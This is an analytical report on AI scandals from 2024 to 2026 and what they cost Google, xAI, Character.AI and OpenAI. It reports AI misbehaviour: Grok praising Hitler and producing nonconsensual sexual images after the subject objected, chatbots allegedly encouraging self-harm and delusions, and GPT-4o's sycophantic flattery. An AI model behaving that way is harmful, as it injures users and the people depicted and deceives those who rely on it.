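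### Six months without pictures of people

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's main AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, said on 26 February that he hoped to restore the feature in the "next couple of weeks". Google took six months, announcing the feature's return on 28 August (Axios, *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people*, 2024). At that point, only paying customers writing in English could generate images of people.

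By then Google had replaced Imagen 2, the image model behind the original feature, with Imagen 3. Google said it had also improved its tests and had people try to make the system fail. The new version would not draw photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, any pictures of children, or very violent or sexual scenes, according to Google's *New in Gemini*.

This restriction lasted far longer than Microsoft's cap on Bing chats, which the company had begun to loosen after four days. The scandal clearly delayed the feature, since Google had it running in February and explained why it was switching it off. It is less clear why the repair took twelve times as long as Hassabis had hoped. The tuning may have been hard to fix, or Google may have waited for Imagen 3 to avoid a second embarrassment with the old model.

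Google made the underlying image model, Imagen 2, available to its cloud customers in April, even though Gemini users still couldn't make pictures of people. The long pause did no obvious lasting damage to Google's position in image generation. A later image editor in Gemini became so popular that the app overtook ChatGPT in iPhone downloads, according to NDTV's *Google's AI Comeback*.

### Model releases and spending

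Google had announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, its newest language model, a week before the pause. The model could take in far more text at once than any other large model. Google opened it to cloud customers in April, released a faster version, Gemini 1.5 Flash, in May and began releasing Gemini 2.0 in December. The images did not delay any announced release of a Gemini language model, though they may have delayed one whose planned date was not published.

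The scandal may have slowed Google's AI work somewhat. Pichai said teams were working "around the clock" on the problem, and some of those people might otherwise have been working on new models. The extra testing he promised could also have slowed later launches. But in May, less than three months after his memo, Google put AI-written summaries at the top of its main search page for everyone in the United States. That launch was much riskier than releasing an image generator, because a wrong answer would reach far more people.

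Alphabet's capital spending shows no sign of a cut after the scandal. In Alphabet's *2023 Q4 Earnings Call* on 30 January, chief financial officer Ruth Porat said that capital expenditure had reached $11 billion in the last quarter of 2023 and would be "notably larger" in 2024 than in 2023. In April, two months after the scandal, she reported $12 billion for the first quarter and expected each later quarter to be roughly at or above that level (Alphabet, *2024 Q1 Earnings Call*, 2024). That implied about $48 billion or more for the year. The actual total was $52.5 billion (Deccan Herald, *Google parent Alphabet plans $75 billion capital expenditures this year*, 2025), over 60% more than the roughly $32 billion spent in 2023.

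Alphabet could also pay for all this without raising money from the stock market. It had $108 billion in cash and securities at the end of March 2024, and its operations had generated $69 billion over the previous year after capital expenditure. In April it started a dividend and a $70 billion buyback, which it probably would not have done if it were short of money for chips.

Alphabet's shares fell 7.5% on 31 January, after Porat announced the larger budget, the only day that spring worse than 26 February. *Alphabet Q4 results top estimates but ad business growth just misses forecasts* reports that advertising growth had also disappointed, so the budget was only part of the reason. In February 2025 the shares fell 9% in late trading after Alphabet reported weak cloud revenue and said it would spend $75 billion that year, when Wall Street expected about $58 billion. Alphabet's managers kept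 raising the budget despite these falls, so a smaller one over an image generator was unlikely to make them cut it.

The scandal might instead have pushed Google to spend more, because the analysts' main complaint was that it was falling behind. In April Google moved more of its model-building teams into Google DeepMind, and Pichai told investors that simpler structures would help the company move faster. He had promised staff "structural changes" in the February memo, so the scandal may have contributed to that decision, but he had already been combining teams before the scandal. Porat attributed the spending to demand from cloud customers, new features in search and the Gemini models, and other large technology companies were raising their budgets too. Two days before it launched the image generator, Alphabet had told investors to expect a big increase in spending in 2024, so the scandal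 can't have prompted that plan.

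## Grok's extremist outputs, 2025

When Elon Musk attacked Gemini as "woke" in 2024, his company xAI already had a rival chatbot, Grok. Grok answers questions in an app and replies publicly to users of X, the social network Musk owns. In 2025 some of those replies promoted a racist conspiracy theory, and others praised Hitler. xAI was private and had no share price, so evidence of what the scandals cost it has to come from its contracts, revenue, funding and spending.

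### The "white genocide" replies

For a few hours on Wednesday 14 May 2025, Grok kept bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever people asked it. One question was about a baseball player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). Musk, who was born in South Africa, had accused its leaders of pushing for such a genocide. When a user asked why it was obsessed with the topic, Grok replied that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the subject, SpaceDaily reported.

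xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, at about 3:15 that morning. The new text told Grok to give a specific answer on a political topic. xAI called the change unauthorised and admitted that it had bypassed the company's code review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). It had given the same kind of explanation for an incident in February, as The Decoder (2025) pointed out.

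xAI reversed the change, published Grok's prompts, promised extra checks on employees who edit them, and said it would set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. These were all repairs to the product, and none required xAI to change how it trained its models. Less than eight weeks later, Grok's replies were worse.

### The July posts

Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025) reports that over the 4 July holiday weekend, xAI added a line to Grok's published instructions telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On Tuesday 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the instruction that day, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). The company also deleted posts and paused Grok's replies on X.

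xAI apologised on 12 July. It said that an update late on 7 July had accidentally brought back old instructions, which changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI then removed the old code, reworked the system around it and published the new prompt. The apology, quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), described the fault as "independent of the underlying language model".

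Musk's account was different. On 9 July he blamed Grok for being "too compliant to user prompts", which let people manipulate it. According to Maginative, he wrote on the day of the apology that he had spent several hours trying to use the system prompt to solve the problem, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

Engineers could fix the fault in hours if xAI's explanation was right, but a full repair needed a better-trained model if Musk was right. He said the next foundation model, V7, should be much better, so the scandal may have influenced how xAI trained it. Neither he nor xAI said that the training would take longer as a result. xAI launched Grok 4, its new flagship, late on 9 July, the day after the posts.

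| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 July | Musk announces that Grok has improved "significantly" |
| 7 July | xAI's faulty update goes live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time |
| 8 July | Grok praises Hitler, and xAI pauses its replies on X |
| 9 July | A Turkish court blocks some of Grok's posts; a Polish minister plans a complaint to the European Commission; X's chief executive resigns; xAI launches Grok 4 |
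| 12 July | xAI apologises; the *Wall Street Journal* reports that SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, will invest $2 billion in xAI |
| 14 July | The US Defense Department announces a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million |

Foreign reactions did little to restrict Grok. The Turkish court objected to insults against religious values, the founder of the republic and President Erdoğan. It blocked about 50 posts but left the chatbot available, according to Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025). bne IntelliNews' *Turkey blocks access to Grok's X account* reported that Turkey later blocked Grok's whole account on X. AP News' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* (2025) describes Poland's plan to report Grok. The European Commission opened no formal investigation of Grok that summer.

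### Selling Grok to the US government

The Defense Department awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million six days after the 8 July posts. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic won contracts of the same size, and the four companies would then compete for individual orders, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025), so xAI could have earned much less than the maximum. Officials had probably chosen the four companies before the posts appeared. The award shows that the posts did not make officials drop xAI, but it is weak evidence that they considered the posts and judged them harmless.

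xAI did lose a deal with the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency. The magazine WIRED obtained emails showing that a planned partnership fell apart after the July posts, according to The Independent's *Trump officials wanted to give Musk's xAI a huge contract*. Two of WIRED's sources believed the posts were the reason. The GSA's statement, which FedScoop published, said only that it treated all companies equally and paced its approvals by their readiness and its own standards.

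The White House then told the GSA to make Grok available "ASAP", according to a later WIRED report described in Landymore's *White House Orders Government Workers to Deploy Elon Musk's "MechaHitler" AI*. On 25 September the GSA announced a deal letting each agency buy Grok for 42 cents until March 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025). OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar deals in August, so xAI was less than two months behind. xAI lost little revenue, since a hundred agencies would have paid $42 in total. The delay may have mattered more because it gave federal employees time to get used to other chatbots.

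Even after the deal, some officials kept Grok from their staff. In February 2026, Grok was still missing from USAi, the GSA's website where federal employees try out AI models, largely because of safety concerns, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026). The site displayed xAI's logo but offered only models from Anthropic, Google and Meta. The military had also relied on Anthropic's Claude, which many in the industry considered more reliable.

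Some of this reluctance predated the July posts, which gave officials another reason to avoid a product that many of them already distrusted. In November 2024, the National Security Agency reviewed several language models and found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with Claude. Under President Biden, the Pentagon's AI office declined to use Grok, partly because its safeguards were weak.

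Despite Grok's extremist outputs, Pentagon leaders agreed in December 2025 to add the chatbot to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, according to Air University. It also reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in January that Grok would go live "later this month". Grok went live on 31 August, seven months late. By then the platform, which had started with only Google's Gemini, had 1.7 million users, according to Fortune (2026).

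The military version of ChatGPT arrived on the same day as Grok, so Grok's record may not explain those seven months. Both products had security accreditation for sensitive unclassified information (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*), and the accreditation process may have caused the wait. Grok also produced sexualised images of real people in early 2026, so any delay caused by scandal may have had little to do with its posts from the previous July.

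In late February 2026 the Pentagon agreed to allow Grok in classified settings, despite warnings from other agencies. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected in a letter to Hegseth, citing the NSA's and GSA's concerns (Warren, 2026). More than 30 organisations had asked the White House to bar Grok from all federal use, according to Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*. By September Musk was sharing a post that said Grok was helping to power America.gov, the government's new AI website, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok is now powering America.gov, the U.S. government's new AI hub* (2026).

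A disagreement over military use of AI had helped xAI. The Pentagon wanted to use AI models for any lawful purpose. xAI agreed, but Anthropic refused because its rules prohibited using Claude for violence, weapons development or surveillance. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to the General Services Administration. For a time at least, Anthropic lost more government business by refusing than xAI had lost after Grok praised Hitler.

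### Advertisers, subscribers and staff

xAI raised $20 billion in January 2026 and merged with SpaceX the next month. When SpaceX prepared to list its shares that spring, it had to publish accounts for its AI unit, which combines xAI and X. The figures come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

| AI unit | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2.6 billion | $3.2 billion |
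| Change in advertising revenue from the year before | −$595 million | +$116 million |
| Research and development costs | $1.2 billion | $5.1 billion |
| Operating loss | $1.6 billion | $6.4 billion |

X lost advertisers in 2024 and regained some of their business in 2025, the year of the scandals. Revenue from X and Grok subscriptions also rose by $365 million. These totals rule out a mass departure of customers, but they don't show whether advertisers cut spending for a few weeks in July or whether revenue would have grown faster without Grok's extremist posts.

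According to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026), the unit earned $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, about a third less than X alone once earned in a quarter when it was called Twitter. Grok's posts did not cause that gap, since the unit's quarterly earnings had already fallen to an average of about $655 million in 2024.

Legal expenses rose by $189 million in 2025. SpaceX doesn't say how much of that was related to Grok, and X was involved in many other disputes. Even the whole increase equals only 1.5% of the $12.7 billion the unit spent on capital expenditure that year.

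X's chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, announced her resignation the day after the July posts. She didn't mention Grok and had reportedly been planning to leave for months. Departures from xAI itself could have done more to slow its research. In March 2026, after a number of people had left, Musk wrote that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up", according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. Some of them may have left because of Grok's reputation, but no public evidence links their departures to the 2025 posts.

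### One man on both sides of the deal

The *Wall Street Journal* reported SpaceX's $2 billion investment, part of a $5 billion funding round, four days after the posts. xAI had opened the round in June, according to heise online's *SpaceX to invest two billion US dollars in xAI*, so SpaceX may have agreed to invest before the 8 July posts rather than deciding to invest despite them.

The unchanged valuation is also poor evidence that outsiders were unconcerned. xAI and X together were worth $113 billion, according to Al Arabiya's *SpaceX to invest $2 billion in Musk's xAI startup, WSJ reports* (2025). Musk had given them the same value when he merged them in March. A private valuation is normally informative because an outside investor has an incentive to bargain it down, but here Musk controlled both the company selling the shares and the company providing 40% of the money.

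Musk did not control every company he ran. He said that Tesla would have invested in xAI "long ago" if it were up to him, but that its shareholders would have to vote on it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Says Tesla Shareholders Will Vote on xAI Investment* (2025). At SpaceX, however, he held 85.1% of the votes by May 2026, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). SpaceX's other shareholders could sell their shares if Grok's outputs embarrassed them, but they couldn't replace Musk or make him cut xAI's budget.

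The merger also gave xAI access to cheaper loans. Some of its debt carried 12.5% interest. In March 2026 SpaceX borrowed $20 billion, at no more than 1.75 percentage points above a benchmark rate, to repay debts of xAI and X. Without SpaceX, xAI would have had to persuade outside lenders to refinance those debts based on its own accounts, which showed a $6.4 billion loss.

Concentrated ownership therefore weakened one of the main ways a scandal could slow xAI, which is investors withdrawing their money. It protected the company less from customers, courts and regulators. It also let Musk largely set the pace of xAI's work. He could have slowed the company after the July posts without anyone's approval, but he chose to launch Grok 4 the next day.

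SpaceX's share price, available since the company listed in June 2026, is only weak evidence of how investors react to later scandals, because most of the company's revenue comes from outside AI. In 2025 the AI unit brought in 17% of revenue, while the satellite internet service Starlink brought in 61%, according to Tunguz.

### Building in Memphis

During these scandals, xAI was expanding its Colossus data centres in and around Memphis, Tennessee, including sites in Mississippi. The AI unit's capital expenditure was $12.7 billion in 2025 and $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026). At that rate it would spend about $31 billion in 2026, more than twice the 2025 total.

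Compute also accounted for most of the increase in research costs in 2025. Chip depreciation, infrastructure and cloud computing made up $3.1 billion of the $3.9 billion increase. The unit took in $16 billion more from loans and other financing than in 2024. Annual accounts would not show a short pause in July, but they are hard to reconcile with a large cut in compute after the scandals.

The main threat to its data centres that SpaceX described to investors was litigation over pollution. Opponents had brought or threatened lawsuits over gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, saying that the company had run them without the required permits. SpaceX had since obtained permits, but it warned that a court could still stop it from using the turbines, which would cut the power available to its data centres. That could directly delay training, but the risk did not depend on what Grok posted on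 X.

By May 2026 SpaceX also had a contract to supply Anthropic with compute for $1.25 billion a month, so Musk's data centres could still earn money from any customers who left Grok for Claude.

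## Deepfakes, from the Taylor Swift images to Grok's sexualised pictures

In the scandals over Bing, Gemini and Grok's posts, chatbots embarrassed the companies that made them. Deepfakes are different because a user chooses the victim, and the company that made the AI tool may have no connection to the website that spreads the result. In three well-known incidents before Grok's images, someone other than the company that made the tool bore the loss.

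### Three incidents before Grok

On the morning of 22 May 2023, Twitter accounts shared a picture, probably AI-made, of black smoke beside the Pentagon. One of them had a paid verification badge and posed as a Bloomberg news feed. The S&P 500 fell by about 0.3% within minutes, then recovered once the local fire department said there had been no explosion. The companies in the index were worth roughly $35 trillion, so the dip briefly erased about $100 billion. Only investors who sold during those minutes lost money, and their buyers gained. Nobody publicly identified the tool behind the picture, so the tool's maker faced no claim.

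In late January 2024, sexually explicit AI images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. One post drew more than 45 million views in the roughly 17 hours before X removed it. X then blocked searches for her name for a couple of days. 404 Media traced the images to a Telegram group whose members recommended Microsoft's free image generator, Designer. Microsoft closed loopholes that had let people get around its ban on such pictures, but there is no public record of it paying a fine or damages. In the week the images spread, Microsoft's market value passed $3 trillion for the first time.

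Also in January 2024, a finance worker in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video call with what turned out to be deepfakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues. The worker made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, or about $25 million. Arup bore the loss and said its financial stability was unaffected. The police didn't name the software the fraudsters used, and its maker is not known to have paid anything.

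Victims of Grok's images had a much clearer target for blame, because Musk's companies had built the image model and owned the social network, and Grok's own account was posting the pictures.

### How Grok's images spread

In late 2025, X added Grok's image editor to the social network, according to Popular AI's *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (2026). A user could reply to a stranger's photo and ask Grok to put the person in a bikini, and Grok would post the edited picture publicly underneath. Baldocchi's *Defective by Design* reports that Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-made content, believes the trend began with adult performers who asked for sexual images of themselves. Other users then made the same requests about people who had not agreed.

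By the end of December, Grok was receiving large numbers of these requests. Ashley St. Clair, a political commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, told Grok that she didn't consent. Grok acknowledged this but kept producing increasingly explicit images of her, according to Hinchliffe's *Investors are pouring money into Elon Musk's xAI* (2026).

According to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Just Raised $20 Billion*, deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh found that Grok's account posted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January 2026, compared with an average of 79 an hour for the next five websites of this kind. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated that Grok had made three million sexualised images of women and children within days, as reported by LexisNexis (2026). At Oh's rate, three million images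 would have taken almost 19 days, so the two estimates probably differ in what they counted. Both imply a far larger volume than any earlier deepfake scandal.

Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that at least 23,000 of the images were child sexual abuse material, and blames X's weak preparation. Internal documents reportedly put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services each year, but X did not mention Grok in any of its three reports, and in one it rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item".

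Musk's AI unit spent $5.1 billion on research and development in 2025, and a much larger safety team would have cost little by comparison. xAI could probably have prevented most of the abuse without slowing its work on new models.

### Restrictions, blocks and investigations

*Amid the deepfake scandal*, from heise online, reported that Grok's account at first called the images "isolated cases" and said the failure had been fixed, but that Grok kept making them. On 9 January X limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers, who could still make the pictures.

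On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people into revealing clothing, and that it would block some images in countries where they were illegal. Musk wrote the same day that Grok's adult setting should still allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults. The Associated Press then found that a free account in California could still produce images of real people without their consent, according to Baldocchi. Reuters found that Grok kept making sexualised pictures when users said that the subject had not agreed, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

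Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia followed the next day, and the Philippines did so later that week. All three had restored access by about the start of February, after X promised safeguards. These blocks were the harshest penalty any government imposed in the first weeks, and xAI lost a few weeks of use in countries that probably provided little of its revenue.

Regulators in richer countries opened investigations, which move much more slowly.

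| Authority | First step on Grok's images | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the UK media regulator | Opened an investigation on 12 January 2026 | Narrowed it in October to X's duties on illegal content; no finding |
| California's attorney general | Announced an investigation on 14 January | Sent a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January; no penalty reported |
| European Commission | Opened an investigation on 26 January | No outcome by 3 December |
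| Paris prosecutors | Added Grok's deepfakes to an existing investigation of X in early January | Opened a criminal investigation, reported in May |

Canada and Japan also opened or widened inquiries in January, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). The EU's €120 million fine against X in December 2025 was for other breaches, including misleading verification badges. The US Justice Department has since backed X's attempt to overturn that fine, as Cook and Chan (2026) reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*.

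The possible penalties are larger than any X has paid. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, or £18 million if that is more, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). For Musk's AI unit, which includes X, 10% of 2025 revenue is $320 million, one-fortieth of the unit's capital expenditure that year. A fine based on all of SpaceX's revenue would be nearer $1.9 billion, enough to affect even xAI's budget.

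In the most serious cases, Ofcom can also ask a court to order advertisers and payment companies to withdraw from a platform, or internet providers to block it. Either measure would hurt X more than most fines, but Ofcom hasn't yet issued even provisional findings.

### The lawsuits

St. Clair sued xAI in New York on 15 January. US law usually protects websites from liability for what their users post, so she argued that xAI was liable for designing a defective product, Grok. xAI sued her in Texas the same day, claiming that X's user agreement barred her from suing in New York.

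On 23 January an anonymous woman from South Carolina filed a class action in California. She had posted a photo of herself fully clothed, and Grok had published an altered version that showed her in a revealing bikini and stayed up for three days. Her complaint alleges that xAI, unlike Google and OpenAI, did not use standard methods to filter sexual and abusive images out of its training data.

xAI has tried to halt this case or move it to northern Texas, and to make the women reveal their names. It has lost both attempts. A judge let the plaintiffs remain anonymous in July, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. In late September a judge refused to pause or transfer the case, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. These rulings concern procedure, and the court has not decided whether xAI is liable.

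A class action on behalf of children followed in March, and another in August alleged that xAI trains Grok on the abusive images it has generated (Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*). On 18 November Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of a website for Muslim women, sued over images that removed her hijab. She alleges that when she reported the images, X hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else (Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images*, 2026).

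Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and the former xAI companies on 23 November, accusing them of misleading consumers about Grok's safeguards. X's safety team replied that users had deliberately evaded its protections. The company had already taken that position in court in July, when it sued a man for using Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*.

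The penalties the two states could collect depend on how the courts count violations. Virginia can seek up to $2,500 for each wilful violation and Oregon up to $25,000. A $1 billion penalty would require at least 400,000 violations in Virginia or 40,000 in Oregon. Oregon wants the court to count each misleading statement, omission or unfair tactic separately, which could produce a much smaller number than counting images.

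The claims about training data could affect model development more directly than a fine would. If a court ordered xAI to remove abusive images from its data and retrain a model, the retraining would take up some of xAI's compute. No court has ordered this, and such an order might cover only the image generator, not xAI's frontier language models.

### The $20 billion round

On 6 January, while Grok was still producing thousands of these images an hour, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, more than the $15 billion it had sought. The investors included Nvidia, Fidelity and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, and Hinchliffe reported an expected valuation of $230 billion. Gizmodo concluded that the backlash hadn't appeared to slow "investor enthusiasm".

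This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the investors had probably decided to take part before the scandal began. The surge in requests began in late December, perhaps two weeks before the announcement, and large funding rounds take much longer than that to arrange. Bloomberg reported that preparations had taken months, according to heise online. Bloomberg had already described a planned $20 billion raise in October 2025, so even the amount above the $15 billion target may have had nothing to do with demand in January.

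A few investors may still have been able to withdraw or ask for better terms in the last days of December, but none is known to have done so. The terms are private, and we don't know when the investors signed binding agreements. Any who had already signed might have had to pay even if the images appalled them.

The scandal was also at an early stage when the round was announced on 6 January. French ministers had reported Grok to prosecutors and the UK technology secretary had called the images "horrific", according to TechCentral.ie's *XAI raises $20bn despite Grok controversy* (2026). But the first national block came four days after the announcement, Ofcom's investigation six days after, and the European Commission's almost three weeks after, so the round doesn't show how investors would have reacted to those actions.

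The plan Bloomberg described also gave some backers reasons to ignore Grok's reputation. It included $12.5 billion of debt to buy Nvidia chips, which xAI would lease. Lenders on such a deal care mainly about the lease payments and the chips' resale value if xAI stopped paying. Nvidia was reportedly ready to invest up to $2 billion, and would get some of its money back through chip sales.

The round left xAI with the money to keep building, and the scandal did not take that money away. The company planned to spend it on data centres and new models.

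### The merger with SpaceX

SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026, less than a month after the round. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion, about 9% more than the figure reported in January. Several governments were investigating Grok by then, but the price is weak evidence that investors didn't care, because this was again a deal between two companies Musk controlled.

In March, Paris prosecutors told US authorities that Musk may have encouraged the controversy to "artificially" boost the value of X and xAI before a stock market listing planned for June, according to eNCA's *French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged deepfakes row to inflate X value*. Controversy can draw users to a social network, and investors pay for growth in users. But the prosecutors have published no evidence that Musk intended this, and the rise in xAI's valuation is poor support for their theory because Musk helped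 set that valuation.

After the merger, xAI could draw on a company with a large satellite business. The AI unit's capital expenditure was $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when the scandal was at its worst, some Asian countries blocked Grok, and British and European investigations began. Most of the spending probably reflected earlier orders for chips and buildings, so it doesn't rule out a small cut to later plans, but it makes it very unlikely that the scandal immediately limited xAI's compute.

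The merger also gave plaintiffs a richer company to sue. Virginia and Oregon named SpaceX itself as a defendant, and a judgment against it would be easier to collect than one against a company with xAI's losses. SpaceX's outside shareholders, including those who invested because of its rocket business, now share the cost of any penalty over Grok.

### What the new laws restrict

Deepfakes have led to more legislation than most other AI scandals, partly because few politicians want to defend sexual images of people who never agreed to them. Most early laws targeted the people and websites that spread the images.

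The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-made ones. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up the removal process, so the 48-hour rule did not yet apply when Grok's images spread. Baldocchi notes that the act gives victims no right to damages.

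The DEFIANCE Act would fill that gap by letting victims sue people who knowingly make or share the images. Senators introduced it in January 2024, days after the Taylor Swift pictures, and the Senate passed it that July, but the House of Representatives did not act. The Senate passed it again, unanimously, on 13 January 2026 in response to Grok's pictures. Victims could collect at least $150,000 from the individuals responsible.

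Legislators began to target the tools in 2026. A Minnesota law in force since 1 August bans apps and websites that let users make such images, with fines of $500,000 per violation, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). xAI sued to block the law, with support from the Justice Department. On 4 September a federal judge refused to suspend it while the case continues, as Klasfeld (2026) reported in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*.

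The EU's ban took effect on 2 December. It covers both systems built to make sexual deepfakes and general systems that a company puts on the market "without reasonable safety measures" to prevent them, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps*. The second category could include Grok.

| Law | Whom it restricts | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act (US) | People who publish the images; platforms | Distribution |
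| DEFIANCE Act (US bill) | People who make or share the images | Use and distribution |
| Minnesota's ban | Companies that offer the tools | The released product |
| EU ban | Companies that sell the tools; people and firms that use them to make the images | The released product and its use |

None of these laws limits how much compute a company may use or how capable its models may become. The Minnesota and EU bans do somewhat affect development, because a company may have to filter its training data or train a model to refuse certain requests before releasing it. This is a small part of a large developer's work, and most of xAI's competitors already did it.

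The EU ban came in a package that also loosened other AI rules. ComplexDiscovery reports that the regulation postponed the core requirements for high-risk AI systems, due to begin in August 2026, until December 2027 and August 2028. The European Commission had proposed the package in November 2025, before the Grok scandal, and members of the European Parliament added the ban.

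## Chatbots linked to suicides and delusions, 2024 to 2026

Grok's deepfakes mostly harmed people who weren't using it, but since 2024 families have also sued AI companies over harm to chatbot users, including teenagers who died by suicide. The defendants include Character.AI, a startup with one product, as well as OpenAI and Google, so the cases allow a rough comparison of how small and large developers cope with similar scandals.

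### The Character.AI lawsuits

Character.AI lets people create and talk to chatbots that imitate fictional characters or real people. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had held sexualised conversations with a *Game of Thrones* chatbot. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) describes another case, in which a chatbot allegedly encouraged a 17-year-old to self-harm and suggested that killing parents was a reasonable response to limits on screen time.

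The families sued Google because of the startup's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. Their lawyers argued that the two men had developed the underlying technology at Google while working on LaMDA, then left in 2021 because Google wouldn't release their chatbot. Google rehired both men in August 2024.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle five cases in four states, according to eWEEK's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits* (2026). They disclosed no terms and admitted no liability. The Florida court then dismissed Garcia's suit, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*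 (2026). Because the cases were settled, no court ruled on whether the chatbots had caused the deaths.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, that April. They allege that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI failed to warn users of the danger, according to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*. They also allege that OpenAI cut short its safety tests of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to launch it in May 2024 before a Google event. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and has told the court that the chatbot urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

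Seven more suits followed in November 2025, four over deaths and three over delusions or breakdowns. One of the plaintiffs, Allan Brooks, says ChatGPT spent weeks convincing him that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. In February 2026 a San Francisco court consolidated twelve cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By 1 December there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reports that the families are still waiting to learn whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible.

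Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued on 14 October. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found that the eight suits mainly accuse the company of advertising its products as safe when they were harmful, especially to children. Most of the claims concern marketing, children's data and the design of ChatGPT. Iowa's suit also includes a count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which bears more directly on how the company develops new models.

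Many future claims are possible. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With about 800 million weekly users, those shares equal about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The estimates don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since many people in a crisis turn to tools they already use.

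### GPT-4o: an update withdrawn and a model users wanted back

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. People posted examples of the model praising absurd business ideas and a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and restored the previous version.

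OpenAI explained in May that it had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favour agreeable answers. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, and it had no specific test for sycophancy. It promised to add one and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

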